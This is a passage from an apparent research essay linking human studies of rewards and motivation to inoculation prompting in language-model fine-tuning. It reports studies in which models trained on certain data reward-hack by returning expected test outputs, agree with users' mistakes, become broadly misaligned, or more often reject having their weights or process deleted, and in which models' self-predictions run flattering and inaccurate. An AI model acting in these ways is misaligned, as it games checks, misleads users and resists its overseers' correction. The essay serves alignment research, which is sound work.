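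The exchange went on for years. In 1999, Robert Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron offered new analyses, including one meant to show that rewards made people feel more self-determined. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999) that this analysis confused whether people think they control the outcome with whether they feel that the act originates with them. Someone paid per puzzle may feel fully in control of their earnings and still feel that they are working for the money.

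In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They found that tangible, expected rewards did harm on interesting tasks when they were only loosely tied to performance, while rewards for dull tasks increased later interest. This brought them closer to their opponents' position, but Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) wrote in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the new analysis appeared to contain the same types of errors as the group's first three.

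Lehtivuori's results favor Deci's side, but he used that side's categories, so his results can't show that the categories are right. He also included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, which leaves out any unpublished null results. In 2026, *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* still treats the effect of rewards for good performance as controversial.

For the comparison with models, the choice of measure matters more than that dispute. Lehtivuori found that rewards clearly harmed people's behavior but did little harm to their reported interest. Rewards for working on a task lowered reported interest by only 0.16 standard deviations, and rewards for doing it well raised it by 0.11, although people later did the task less in both cases. A person may therefore still call a puzzle interesting while picking it up less often, just as a model's description of itself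 may not match its answers.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. According to the 2013 review, virtually all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with children. Lehtivuori's separate analysis of workplace studies found no significant overall link between rewards and employees' interest in their work. The correlation between pay for performance and interest was 0.05, and it was −0.10 where employees saw the pay more as control than as feedback on their performance. These correlations come from surveys, so they don't show whether the pay affected employees' interest.

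### Why a reward might do harm

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett explained their result by discounting, and Greene and colleagues gave the same explanation in 1976. On this account, a child who drew for a ribbon can attribute her drawing to the ribbon, so she gives less weight to her own interest. The outside reason need not be a reward. Lepper and Greene found in 1975 that children who believed an adult was watching them through a camera while they worked on puzzles chose the puzzles less often later.

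Deci and Ryan's alternative, cognitive evaluation theory, holds that people need to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own. People can take a reward as a sign that they did well, which supports the first need, or feel controlled by it, which frustrates the second. The reward's effect depends on which of these is stronger. The theory easily explains why praise helps and why rewards for good performance, which both inform and control, have mixed results. It is also hard to refute, because researchers can decide after the fact that a harmful reward must have felt controlling. A direct test compares praise that pressures people with praise that only informs them. Deci's side says that pressuring praise does harm, but Cameron and Pierce point out that few studies made the comparison and that Tang and Hall found no significant effect.

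The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that a reward carries information about the task. Suppose an employer knows how unpleasant a job is and the worker does not. The worker values success at V, expects to succeed with probability θ, and receives a bonus *b* for succeeding. Let *c* be the cost of the effort and σ the worker's own rough impression of it. The worker accepts if

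θ(V + *b*) ≥ E[ *c* | σ, *b* ],

where the right-hand side is the cost the worker expects, given both that impression and the size of the bonus. An employer has more reason to offer a large bonus for an unpleasant job, so a large bonus raises the expected cost. In the model's equilibrium it still makes people more willing to work while it lasts. Once the employer withdraws it, *b* disappears from the left-hand side but the worker's gloomier estimate remains, and the worker is less willing than if no one had ever offered a bonus.

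All three accounts fit the basic result, but they differ in other situations.

| Situation | Discounting | Loss of felt autonomy | Reward as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera and no reward | Harm | Harm | Harm only if it reveals something bad about the task |
| Praise | Little effect, unless people acted to get it | Helps, unless it puts pressure on people | Helps if it is credible news about ability |
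| A reward that a lottery assigns | Harm | Harm if it feels controlling | No harm |
| A task people know well | Harm, though less if they are sure of their interest | Harm | Little harm |

The nursery school result is hard for Bénabou and Tirole to explain, since the children had already drawn with the pens and hardly needed to infer from an adult's offer what drawing was like. Their account fits a later experiment better. In 1982, Lepper, Greene and two colleagues told preschool children that they had to do one of two equally attractive drawing activities before they could do the other. The children came to prefer the second activity. They may have inferred that anything an adult makes a condition for something else must be the less pleasant of the two. But discounting predicts the same result, because the children had done the first activity in order to get to the second.

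Discounting also has problems as an explanation. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues reported in 1972 that rewards lowered fifth graders' interest in some games, but only two of the 36 rewarded children mentioned the reward when asked a week later why they had played. Rachel Karniol and Ross found in 1976 that kindergarten children often assume the opposite of discounting, that a child who gets a prize for playing with a toy likes it more. The children in the Good Player experiment were even younger, so if discounting explains what they did, it can't have been an explicit inference like an adult's. In a 1980 study by Bruce Williams, which Cameron and Pierce cite, attractive rewards offset the harm that unattractive ones caused. Under discounting, a more attractive reward should do more harm, because it better explains the act. But this is a single study, and an attractive prize may also make children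 feel better about everything connected with it.

Researchers have not settled on any of the three accounts. As with dissonance and self-perception, some are easier to apply to a language model than others. The account based on a loss of felt autonomy requires a learner that can feel controlled. The other two require only that the learner's response to an activity depends on the circumstances in which the activity occurred. The children's poor explanations of their own behavior suggest that this dependence can arise without a deliberate judgment.

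### Preventing a disposition and weakening one

Overjustification and insufficient justification both concern outside reasons, but they differ in whether the person already has the disposition. The twenty dollars kept students from forming a new disposition, so they ended up close to their control group. The children already had a disposition, which the promised award weakened, and they ended up well below their control group.

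Inoculation prompting is meant to keep the model near its starting point, as the twenty dollars did for people. To tell whether it has worked, developers need to compare the inoculated model with both the original model and a copy trained without the instruction. Comparing it with the original shows whether the model learned any of the behavior despite the instruction, and comparing it with the copy shows how much the instruction helped.

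Overjustification could weaken behavior that developers want to keep. If a model already answers politely and training adds an instruction to be polite, the human findings suggest that the model might be less polite after the instruction is removed than it was before training. The instruction could also prevent a model from learning a wanted habit it did not already have, such as the capital letters in Tan and colleagues' work. Both outcomes would harm wanted traits, but only a drop below the original model's level would resemble the children who stopped drawing.

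Human experiments support the possible side effect of inoculation more firmly than its benefit. Many experiments have found that a reward weakens an existing interest, and the results mostly agree when people expect payment for an interesting task. There is less evidence that an outside reason prevents a new attitude from forming, and the 39-laboratory test of choice did not add to it. Model training differs from both kinds of experiment, so these results do not carry over directly to models, but they make the human parallel a weak reason to trust inoculation.

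Rewards can also help to create an interest. Lisa Bardach and Kou Murayama argued in 2025 that people who start learning for a reward often discover that learning is rewarding in itself. They add that further outside incentives may then interfere. The same reward could therefore help build a disposition early on and weaken it later.

### When a reason helps people adopt a rule

Parents and teachers often want a child to keep tidying up or doing arithmetic after they stop insisting on it, which is the opposite of what inoculation is for. In 1994, Deci, Haleh Eghrari, Brian Patrick and Dean Leone studied how this kind of persistence develops, using a dull task: students watched a computer screen and pressed a key whenever a dot of light appeared.

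The experimenters varied whether they gave students a reason for the exercise (it could improve their concentration), whether they admitted that it was not much fun, and whether they phrased the instructions as a choice or told students what they "should" and "must" do. They then left the students alone, free to continue or do something else. The reason, the admission and the choice each made students more likely to continue the boring exercise when no one was asking them to.

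Deci and colleagues also asked whether the students who continued had accepted the activity. When the instructions had included at least two of the three features, students who spent more time on the dots also tended to describe the task as more useful, more enjoyable and more freely chosen. With one feature or none, the relation was reversed. The experimenters concluded that the students who continued after those instructions had taken in the rule as a pressure on themselves without coming to agree with it, a state they called introjection. Kelman would have called only the first group's behavior internalized, but counting how often students went on with the task would not have distinguished the two groups.

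An outside reason can therefore weaken or strengthen an interest, depending on its content. A prize or an order lets people attribute the act to something other than themselves, while an explanation of why the act is worthwhile gives them a reason to repeat it after the request ends. If models resembled people in this respect, an inoculation prompt that simply demanded insecure code would protect better against internalization than one that gave good reasons to write it.

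## First view: the instruction explains the behavior away

According to the account closest to the human research, a language model implicitly represents the assistant whose replies it writes, and every training example is evidence about that assistant. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests an assistant that is careless or means harm, which would also give bad advice on other subjects. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a decent assistant might have written the same answer, so the example is only weak evidence of bad character. Training on it therefore hardly changes how the model represents the assistant or how it behaves on unrelated questions.

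This argument depends on two claims. The first is that an act is less informative about whoever did it when its cause is known, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The second, that training uses examples as evidence in this way, is much harder to establish.

### How much a known cause should count

The psychologist Harold Kelley gave discounting its standard formulation in the early 1970s. He wrote that the role of a cause is "discounted if other causes are also present" (quoted in Pirok, 1983, *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*). *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of a woman who has a new lawn sprinkler. She finds the grass wet in the morning and assumes that the sprinkler worked. Then she reads that it rained overnight. Rain doesn't stop a sprinkler from working, but she becomes less sure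 that hers did because the rain is enough to explain the wet grass.

Kelley's principle gives the direction in which a judgment should move, and in 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick used probability theory to work out how far. Khemlani and Oppenheimer list four factors that the size of the change depends on: how common the original cause is, how reliably a cause produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many alternatives there are. Under most assumptions about these factors, a rational person should discount.

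Suppose that 5% of assistants have a bad disposition. Those that have it perform a certain bad act 90% of the time, and the rest do so 2% of the time. Of 1,000 assistants, 50 have the disposition and 45 of these perform the act, as do 19 of the other 950. So an observer who sees the act should put the probability of a bad disposition at 45 out of 64:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70.

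Now add an instruction that would produce the act by itself with probability *s*, whatever the assistant's disposition. The act fails to happen only if the instruction does not produce it and the assistant would not have done it anyway. Its probability is therefore 1 − 0.1(1 − *s*) for an assistant with the bad disposition and 1 − 0.98(1 − *s*) for one without. For a weak instruction, with *s* = 0.1, these come to 0.91 and 0.118, and the observer's estimate is

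(0.05 × 0.91) / (0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.118) = 0.0455 / 0.1576 ≈ 0.29.

For a strong instruction, with *s* = 0.9, they come to 0.99 and 0.902:

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.902) = 0.0495 / 0.9064 ≈ 0.055.

The estimate is almost back at its original 5% because the instruction makes decent assistants much more likely to perform the act. Without an instruction, a bad assistant is 45 times as likely as a decent one to perform it. The weak instruction reduces that ratio to 7.7, and the strong one reduces it to 1.1.

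In this example the estimate can approach 5% but never fall below it. That fits the students paid twenty dollars but not the children who drew less after working for an award. Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting level explaining away and a fall below it discounting, although many researchers use the terms interchangeably. A fall below the starting level requires the causes to be related, as a more general formula shows. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, derives it from Morris and Larrick's approach. With B for the bad disposition, A for the act and C for the circumstances, it reads

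P(B | A, C) = P(B) × [P(C | B) / P(C)] × [P(A | B, C) / P(A | C)].

The last factor compares how likely the act is for someone with the disposition with how likely it is for people in general, as in the example. The middle factor is 1 if the circumstances are unrelated to the disposition. But if adults mostly offer prizes for things that children dislike, the prize is a sign of low interest. The middle factor is then below 1, and the estimate of the child's interest can end up lower than it began.

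The example also treats a single act, while fine-tuning uses thousands. If each training answer counted as separate evidence, then even with the strong instruction's ratio of 1.1, the probability of a bad disposition would reach about 0.85 after 50 answers. One of Tan and colleagues' experiments used 6,000 insecure examples. To keep the probability below 0.10 after that many, the instruction would have to produce the act in all but about one of every 7,000 tries. No one has shown that inoculation prompts are nearly that reliable, yet they work. So either the examples count for much less when they repeat each other, or training does not weigh evidence in this way. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for predicting which instructions should protect better than for estimating how much protection they give.

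### Evidence from fine-tuning

The first evidence for this view predates the term inoculation prompting. When Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, they also trained models on insecure code that users requested for educational reasons. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions, though later researchers brought some misalignment back with cues. Tan and colleagues found that such models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the educational context. Whether training on insecure code causes broad misalignment therefore depends partly on what the request implies about why the assistant wrote the code.

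Tan and colleagues' own main result extends this to data with nothing visibly bad in it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, reward hacking and a new set of answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The unpopular tastes also produced emergent misalignment, while a matching set of popular tastes did not. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant." substantially reduced misalignment in all three cases, and it also worked in GPT-4.1-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in all three data sets and that the line explains this intent away.

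The line did not stop the models from learning the narrow habits. When tested without it, they still wrote insecure code, still cheated on tasks like those in the reward-hacking data and still preferred unpopular things, such as recorder solos, more often than before training. The explaining-away view predicts this. An instruction to be evil explains apparent malice but gives no particular reason to like recorder solos, so the model still has to learn that taste.

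This view is weakest in assuming that the model associates odd tastes with malice, because the main evidence for that assumption is the misalignment it is supposed to explain. A better test would measure, before any fine-tuning, whether a model assigns a higher probability to harmful replies from an assistant after reading that assistant's praise of recorder solos. The existing result also fits the rival account that the instruction leaves the model little to learn.

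### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic develop the explaining-away view into a general account of fine-tuning in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict text well, a language model has to represent the people and characters who produce it, including their knowledge, aims and temperament. They propose that later training mainly selects and refines one such character, called the Assistant. They expect training on a prompt and answer to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

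This accounts for some odd results that have nothing to do with malice. Models trained to use archaic bird names have gone on to state that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't imply anything about the number of states, but a nineteenth-century writer would probably have used those names and given that number. A character may connect insecure code and threats to humanity in a similar way.

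Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by comparing it to a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act. Their movements may be much the same, but the setting determines what the praise reinforces. Similarly, writing insecure code on request is consistent with being helpful.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that characters matter in this process. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o in which researchers found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening the pattern increased the bad behavior, and weakening it reduced the behavior. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found internal directions for traits such as "evil" that both system prompts and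 training data could shift. A prompt and a training set can therefore act on the same representation of character. An instruction must act on that representation if it is to keep training from changing it. A more direct test would compare this activity in inoculated and ordinary fine-tuned models, with the instruction absent from both prompts.

A stricter version of the theory treats fine-tuning as an update of probabilities. Each answer raises the probability of the hypotheses about its writer that predicted it and lowers the probability of the others. If this is right, the arithmetic above roughly describes training itself. Marks and colleagues consider this version "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, and they are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character accounts for. Their looser version is easier to defend but predicts less, because a researcher can nearly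 always think of a character that fits a result after seeing it.

### Doing as told and doing what is allowed

Marks and colleagues describe the effect of an inoculation prompt in two ways that are easy to confuse. They write that requesting insecure code makes it evidence of "benign instruction-following", so an assistant might reason "I was told to". They also write that the prompt presents the unwanted answer as acceptable behavior, so an assistant might instead reason "this is acceptable here". These excuses should differ in how well they protect the model from internalizing the behavior and in their side effects.

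Permission explains an act less well than an order does, because it removes a reason against the act without supplying a cause for it. A decent assistant may still decline. If permission raised a decent assistant's chance of performing the act from 0.02 to 0.3 and left a bad assistant's chance at 0.9, the probability of a bad disposition after the act would be 0.045 / 0.33, or about 0.14. That is well below the 0.70 without permission, but higher than under the strong order. Permission could explain the behavior away more fully if it changed what the act was. For example, someone who pushes another actor in a play is not bullying anyone, so there is no bad act to explain.

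If the explanation is "I was told to," the act is still bad and the training examples show an assistant that does bad things on request, so training could make the model more willing to obey harmful requests. Tan and colleagues expected inoculation to weaken refusals for a similar reason, and they tested insecure-code models on a standard set of harmful requests. The inoculated models gave slightly more harmful replies than those fine-tuned without an instruction, but the difference was not significant. If the explanation is "This is acceptable here," the model might instead conclude that the act is acceptable in similar situations where nobody has allowed it, much as students given a good reason kept watching for dots of light.

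The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant." worked on all three data sets, but it doesn't fit either excuse well, because it orders no specific act and makes none acceptable. Read as a description, it is even evidence that the assistant is bad. If such lines appeared ten times as often with bad assistants as with decent ones, the probability of a bad disposition would rise to about 0.37, even if the line produced the act as reliably as the strong instruction did. The explaining-away view can explain the result only if the model treats the line as a part to play and not as information about the Assistant. The school play suggests how that could happen, but doesn't show that models actually treat the line this way.

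### Whether models have a self-picture to update

The view also assumes that a model's understanding of itself affects its behavior. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by changing that understanding directly. They fine-tuned five open-weight models to identify "I" with one of five things: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short exchanges and removed any statement of a wish, intention or value, so that the examples described only what the model was and the conditions under which it would cease to exist.

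The fine-tuned models then read scenarios in which someone proposed to end one of the five things permanently. Those that identified with their weights rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for the running process but only 8 for the goal. Hao and Ho also asked which attributes the models would carry over to a new deployment. Across all three measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. Most versions became less resistant to changes that did not threaten what they identified with, so the training had not simply made them more resistant to change in general.

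This is good evidence that a description of the self can change choices that the training never mentioned, but that is only half of what the explaining-away view needs. Hao and Ho tested whether a description affects choices, whereas inoculation is supposed to stop a model's acts from shaping its description of itself. The choices were also answers to written scenarios, which may differ from what a model would do with real control over its own weights.

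Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give a reason to doubt that this picture is about any particular model. They measured behavior in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, reward hacking and lying under pressure, and asked models to predict how often they would do such things in different situations. The correlation between prediction and behavior was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior even better, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering.

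These results rule out the simplest form of the view, in which a model has knowledge of its own traits and revises it after each example. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which requires only general knowledge of how different kinds of assistant behave. The models in the study seem to have this knowledge, and they need not be able to report it, just as the rewarded children could not say why they had played. But if the knowledge is about assistants in general, the human parallel is more like a reader judging a character than a person working out their own attitudes.

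*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's apparent attitude depends on having had a choice. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. The prompt either assigned a position or offered a free choice while hinting that an essay for one side would be more useful. Before the rating, GPT-4o was told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with 150 trials in each condition.

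| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| On an unrelated topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of essay was 2.32 standard deviations when the model had a choice and 1.76 when it didn't, so ordering it to write the essay removed about a quarter of the gap. Another model's ratings of the essays gave no sign that better arguments explained the difference. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the remaining shift may be a "context window effect", in which a favorable essay earlier in the conversation makes favorable text more likely later. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues argue that the effect of choice is also a context effect, since irrelevant details of a prompt can change answers a great deal too. The original team's *Reply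 to Cummins et al.* (2025) maintains that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and offers new data against the objection.

For fine-tuning, the dispute matters less than that the experiment changed no weights. It took place within one conversation, and a new conversation would have started from the same model, so the study cannot show that an order prevents lasting change. At most it shows that GPT-4o responds differently to text about choosing and text about obeying, which a model would have to do for an instruction to explain its behavior away. Even then, GPT-4o may have been imitating how people are supposed to behave. It showed the effect of choice that 39 laboratories failed to find in students, and descriptions of the classic experiments are common in the kind of text that language models learn from.

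### Readers discount too little

The training answers are usually someone else's work, so the closest human experiments may be ones where people read an essay and judge its author. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The exam question either let the author choose a side or assigned one. Readers estimated the author's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

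| Essay | Author chose the side | Instructor assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 |
| Against Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 |

If instructors assign sides without regard to opinion and everyone complies equally well, an assigned essay is no evidence of its author's opinion, and the two figures in the last column should be the same. They differ by 21 points, so knowing about the assignment only halved the 42-point difference found when the author had a choice. Readers also disagreed far more about the author of an assigned pro-Castro essay than about the other authors. Jones and Harris inferred that some readers had taken the essay at face value while others had largely disregarded it.

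Psychologists still disagree about whether people discount too little in general. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite researchers who think so, others who think people discount too much, and others who think they get it about right. Jennings offers a reason why readers may be reasoning consistently and still get it wrong. He assumes that they expect an assigned essay to land between the author's own attitude *a* and the requested position *p*:

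expected position = *a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*,

where *s* runs from 0, for no pressure, to 1, for pressure that nobody can resist. As long as readers believe that *s* is below 1, a convincing essay tells them something about its author. With *s* = 0.6, the formula reproduces the pattern Jones and Harris found. On this reading the students' logic was sound, but they underestimated how far an assignment determines what people write.

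The formula also applies when the essay does not match the request. Suppose *s* = 0.75 and the request is for a moderately favorable essay (+2 on a scale from −4 to +4). An essay at +3 suggests that the writer's own view is about +2.2. An essay at only +1 suggests a view of −0.7, which means the writer opposes the position and complied reluctantly. Jones and Harris observed the same thing in later experiments, where readers concluded that people who wrote evenhanded essays opposed the side they had been assigned.

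If models work this way, an instruction to behave worse than the assistant does in the training answers should be especially protective. An assistant told to be evil that merely praises recorder solos looks rather harmless, which would help explain why an extreme instruction worked on mild data. If the instruction is milder than the answers, the excess should remain as evidence of bad character. No inoculation study has been designed to test this difference, but such a study would distinguish the explaining-away view from its rivals better than most existing tests.

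### Predictions for training

Together, the arithmetic and the human experiments lead to six predictions, some of them better supported than others.

1. The outside cause must be strong. An instruction that would rarely produce the behavior by itself should protect little, as the fall from 0.70 to only 0.29 illustrates. Protection should also be incomplete, because readers discount too little even when they know about an assignment.

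2. Developers must state the cause while they train the behavior. The formula does not require this, since the sprinkler's owner can learn about the rain hours later and still change her mind. Training does, because the weights change in response to each answer and the prompt in front of it, and the model does not normally revisit old examples when new information arrives. Children who heard an extra reason only after leaving a toy alone did not change their minds either.

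3. The cause must be relevant to the behavior. A strongly worded instruction about something else does not make a decent assistant more likely to write insecure code, so it should not protect. Among relevant instructions, those that ask for at least as much as the answers contain should work best.

4. An outside cause should prevent a disposition better than it reverses one. Bad answers under a fully sufficient instruction carry no evidence either way. They would leave a model with a 5% probability of a bad disposition at 5%, but they would also leave one at 70% where it was.

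5. An instruction should weaken wanted traits as well. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the behavior is good, so a model should also learn less of a new habit that developers want. A drop below its original level would need something more, such as a learned association between being told to be polite and not being polite otherwise.

6. Behavior that the model generates itself should be protected less than behavior in answers that someone else supplied. This prediction rests on the students whose self-esteem rose after they had to make up flattering answers. It is the least secure of the six, because the formula does not imply it and Dubiński and colleagues found that cues brought back less misalignment after training on a model's own answers.

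## Second view: the instruction leaves the model less to learn

If an instruction already makes the model likely to give the bad answer, the training error is small and the weights change little. The model's behavior therefore changes little once developers remove the instruction. This explanation is simpler than the explaining-away view because it relies only on the ordinary mechanics of training and doesn't assume that training revises a picture of the assistant's character. Tan and colleagues suggest it themselves, proposing that an instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

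### The arithmetic of a small error

In supervised fine-tuning, the error on a training answer is its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the answer. Suppose for simplicity that the model chooses among complete answers. It gives each answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

A training step then pushes up the score of the training answer with strength 1 − *p*, which comes from the slope of the loss.

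| Prompt | Probability of the bad answer | Loss | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| With an instruction that asks for it | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The instruction cuts the first push to about a fifth, but the model still learns other habits in the same answer as usual. An instruction to write in Spanish does not make capital letters more likely, so the push toward capitals should stay close to full strength.

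Training takes many steps, however, and continues until the bad answer is nearly certain. Suppose it stops when that answer has a probability of 99% under the training prompt. Measured in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a model trained without the instruction has to go from −3.89 to 4.60, a rise of 8.49. With the instruction, it starts at 1.39 and has to rise by only 3.21. If this whole rise carries over to ordinary prompts, the probability of the bad answer on those prompts goes from 2% to 34%. With an instruction that produced the bad answer 98% of the time, it would have risen to only 4%.

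On this view, protection depends heavily on how strong the instruction is, and long training can weaken it. If training continued until the bad answer reached 99.9% under the weaker instruction, it would reach 84% on ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments, where inoculation protected less after more training steps. They suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the instruction, but in the example above, protection fades even though the model understands the instruction throughout.

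### A theory of how much carries over

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues sketch a theory that doesn't depend on a particular formula for the loss. They write *T*(*M*, *C*) for how strongly a model *M* shows a trait *T* in a context *C*. The original model is *M*₀, the ordinary prompt is *C*₀, and *C*ₛ is the same prompt with an instruction *s* added. *O* is the oversight (the example answers or rewards used in training), and *T*\*(*O*) is the level of the trait that best fits it.

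They assume that training succeeds completely, so that a model trained under the instruction ends up showing the trait at level *T*\*(*O*) when the instruction is present. Training has then moved the trait from *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ) to *T*\*(*O*) in that context. A share *k* of this movement carries over to the ordinary prompt. With *M*ₛ for the trained model, this gives

*T*(*M*ₛ, *C*₀) − *T*(*M*₀, *C*₀) = *k* [ *T*\*(*O*) − *T*(*M*₀, *C*ₛ) ].

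The left side is how much of the trait the model has gained when tested without the instruction. The bracket is how far the instruction alone fell short of the training data. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the training answers score 90, and an instruction raises the original model to 80. If everything carries over (*k* = 1), the trained model ends at 20, compared with 90 after training without the instruction. An instruction that raised the original model to 95 would leave the trained model at 5, less flattering than it began, because training would have lowered the flattery from 95 to 90.

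The same equation applies to the wanted trait, which developers want to increase as much as possible. They therefore need an instruction that elicits the unwanted trait at least as strongly as the data shows it and has little effect on the wanted one. They also need *k* to be close to 1, because a small *k* would keep the wanted trait out of ordinary conversations along with the unwanted one.

To test the theory, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer everyday requests in a style that combined two traits, then fine-tuned the same model on the answers. When the answers were playful and brief, training with an instruction to be brief taught the model almost no brevity but almost as much playfulness as training without the instruction. When the answers were empathetic and playful, training with an instruction to be playful also kept the model from learning empathy, the trait the researchers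 wanted. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction had already elicited some empathy.

The researchers also estimated *k* for eight traits under four combinations of training data and instruction. The estimates were consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes, so most of what the model learned in this experiment was not tied to the instruction. But the traits were mild matters of style, and the same model wrote the answers, learned from them and graded the results. Wichers and colleagues describe the theory as too incomplete to predict every case accurately.

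### Does a stronger instruction protect better?

In their main experiments, Wichers and colleagues used four kinds of training data, each of which taught something useful along with something unwanted. For every candidate instruction, they measured how strongly it elicited the unwanted behavior before training and how well training with it protected the model from learning that behavior. The last column gives the correlation between the two measurements.

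| Task and model | Unwanted behavior in the data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems (Mixtral Instruct) | Returning the expected test result without solving the problem | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | Giving high scores to any review that mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors (Gemma 2B Instruct) | Telling users that their answer is right | 0.57 |
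| Replies to Reddit posts (Qwen2-7B base) | Abusing the person who posted | 0.69 |

Inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior in all four, though not with every instruction. The researchers also ran the Python task on Qwen2-7B base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions. With two of the four instructions, it solved more problems after fine-tuning than before, even though every training answer was a cheat. It probably still learned correct syntax and how to respond to a request by training on those answers. In the review task, the researchers reversed the link between ambiance and high scores for the test, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the misleading link. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the programming language C#, did much worse.

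A side result from the arithmetic task fits the less-to-learn view particularly well. The training answers praised users and told them they were right. When the training prompts included instructions to praise the user, the trained model praised people less but still agreed with their mistakes. The instructions had made praise likely without making agreement likely, so the model still had to learn to agree.

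The correlations support this view less strongly than they may appear to. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in how well instructions protect. Wichers and colleagues also included neutral and unrelated instructions, so part of each correlation reflects the difference between asking for the behavior and asking for something else.

Some results don't fit this view. Three instructions in the arithmetic task elicited a lot of agreement but protected poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In the Python task, none of the instructions made Qwen2-7B base cheat before training, yet they all protected it to some degree. According to the equation, an instruction that elicits no cheating should give no protection when *k* is 1. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model does not reliably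 follow instructions, which explains the lack of cheating but not the protection.

Counting how often a behavior appears may be too crude a measure of how much the model has left to learn. An instruction could raise the probability of a training answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the answer might still not appear in a hundred attempts. The first training update would be almost as strong, but the log odds would need to rise by 13.8 less. The model may also have learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, which would have reduced the error on later examples.

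Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, define a measure that would detect such hidden changes. For a request *x* and a training answer *y*, it is

*A* = log π₀(*y* | *x*, *C*ₛ) − log π₀(*y* | *x*, *C*₀),

where π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to the answer. They treat training as if it rewarded each answer according to how much more probable the training signal makes it than the original model did. Adding the instruction raises the original model's probability, so it subtracts β*A* from the reward left to learn, where β is a constant that sets the scale of the reward. Bergen and colleagues call this "explaining away in input space", although the formula contains no assistant, motive or excuse. The term explaining away can therefore describe either an inference about character or a subtraction of log probabilities, and evidence for the subtraction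 is not evidence for the inference.

### Replacing the instruction with extra weights

If an instruction works by making the bad answers likely, anything else that makes them likely should work too, as long as developers can remove it afterward. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023) tested a version of this idea before inoculation prompting had a name. The researchers trained a removable set of parameters, called "security vectors", on 100 harmful examples. They kept the vectors active while fine-tuning a model on a much larger harmful data set, then removed them. The resulting model was about as safe as the original and could still learn a new task from data mixed with harmful examples. However, its reasoning got worse, as it did after ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful data, so the vectors did not block every effect of that data.

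*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to unwanted traits more generally. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train and attach to a model without changing its original weights. The method has three steps.

1. The developers train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. These can come from a different source than the main training data.
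2. They attach this adapter, freeze its weights, and train a second adapter on the main data, which shows both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. They discard the first adapter and release the model with only the second.

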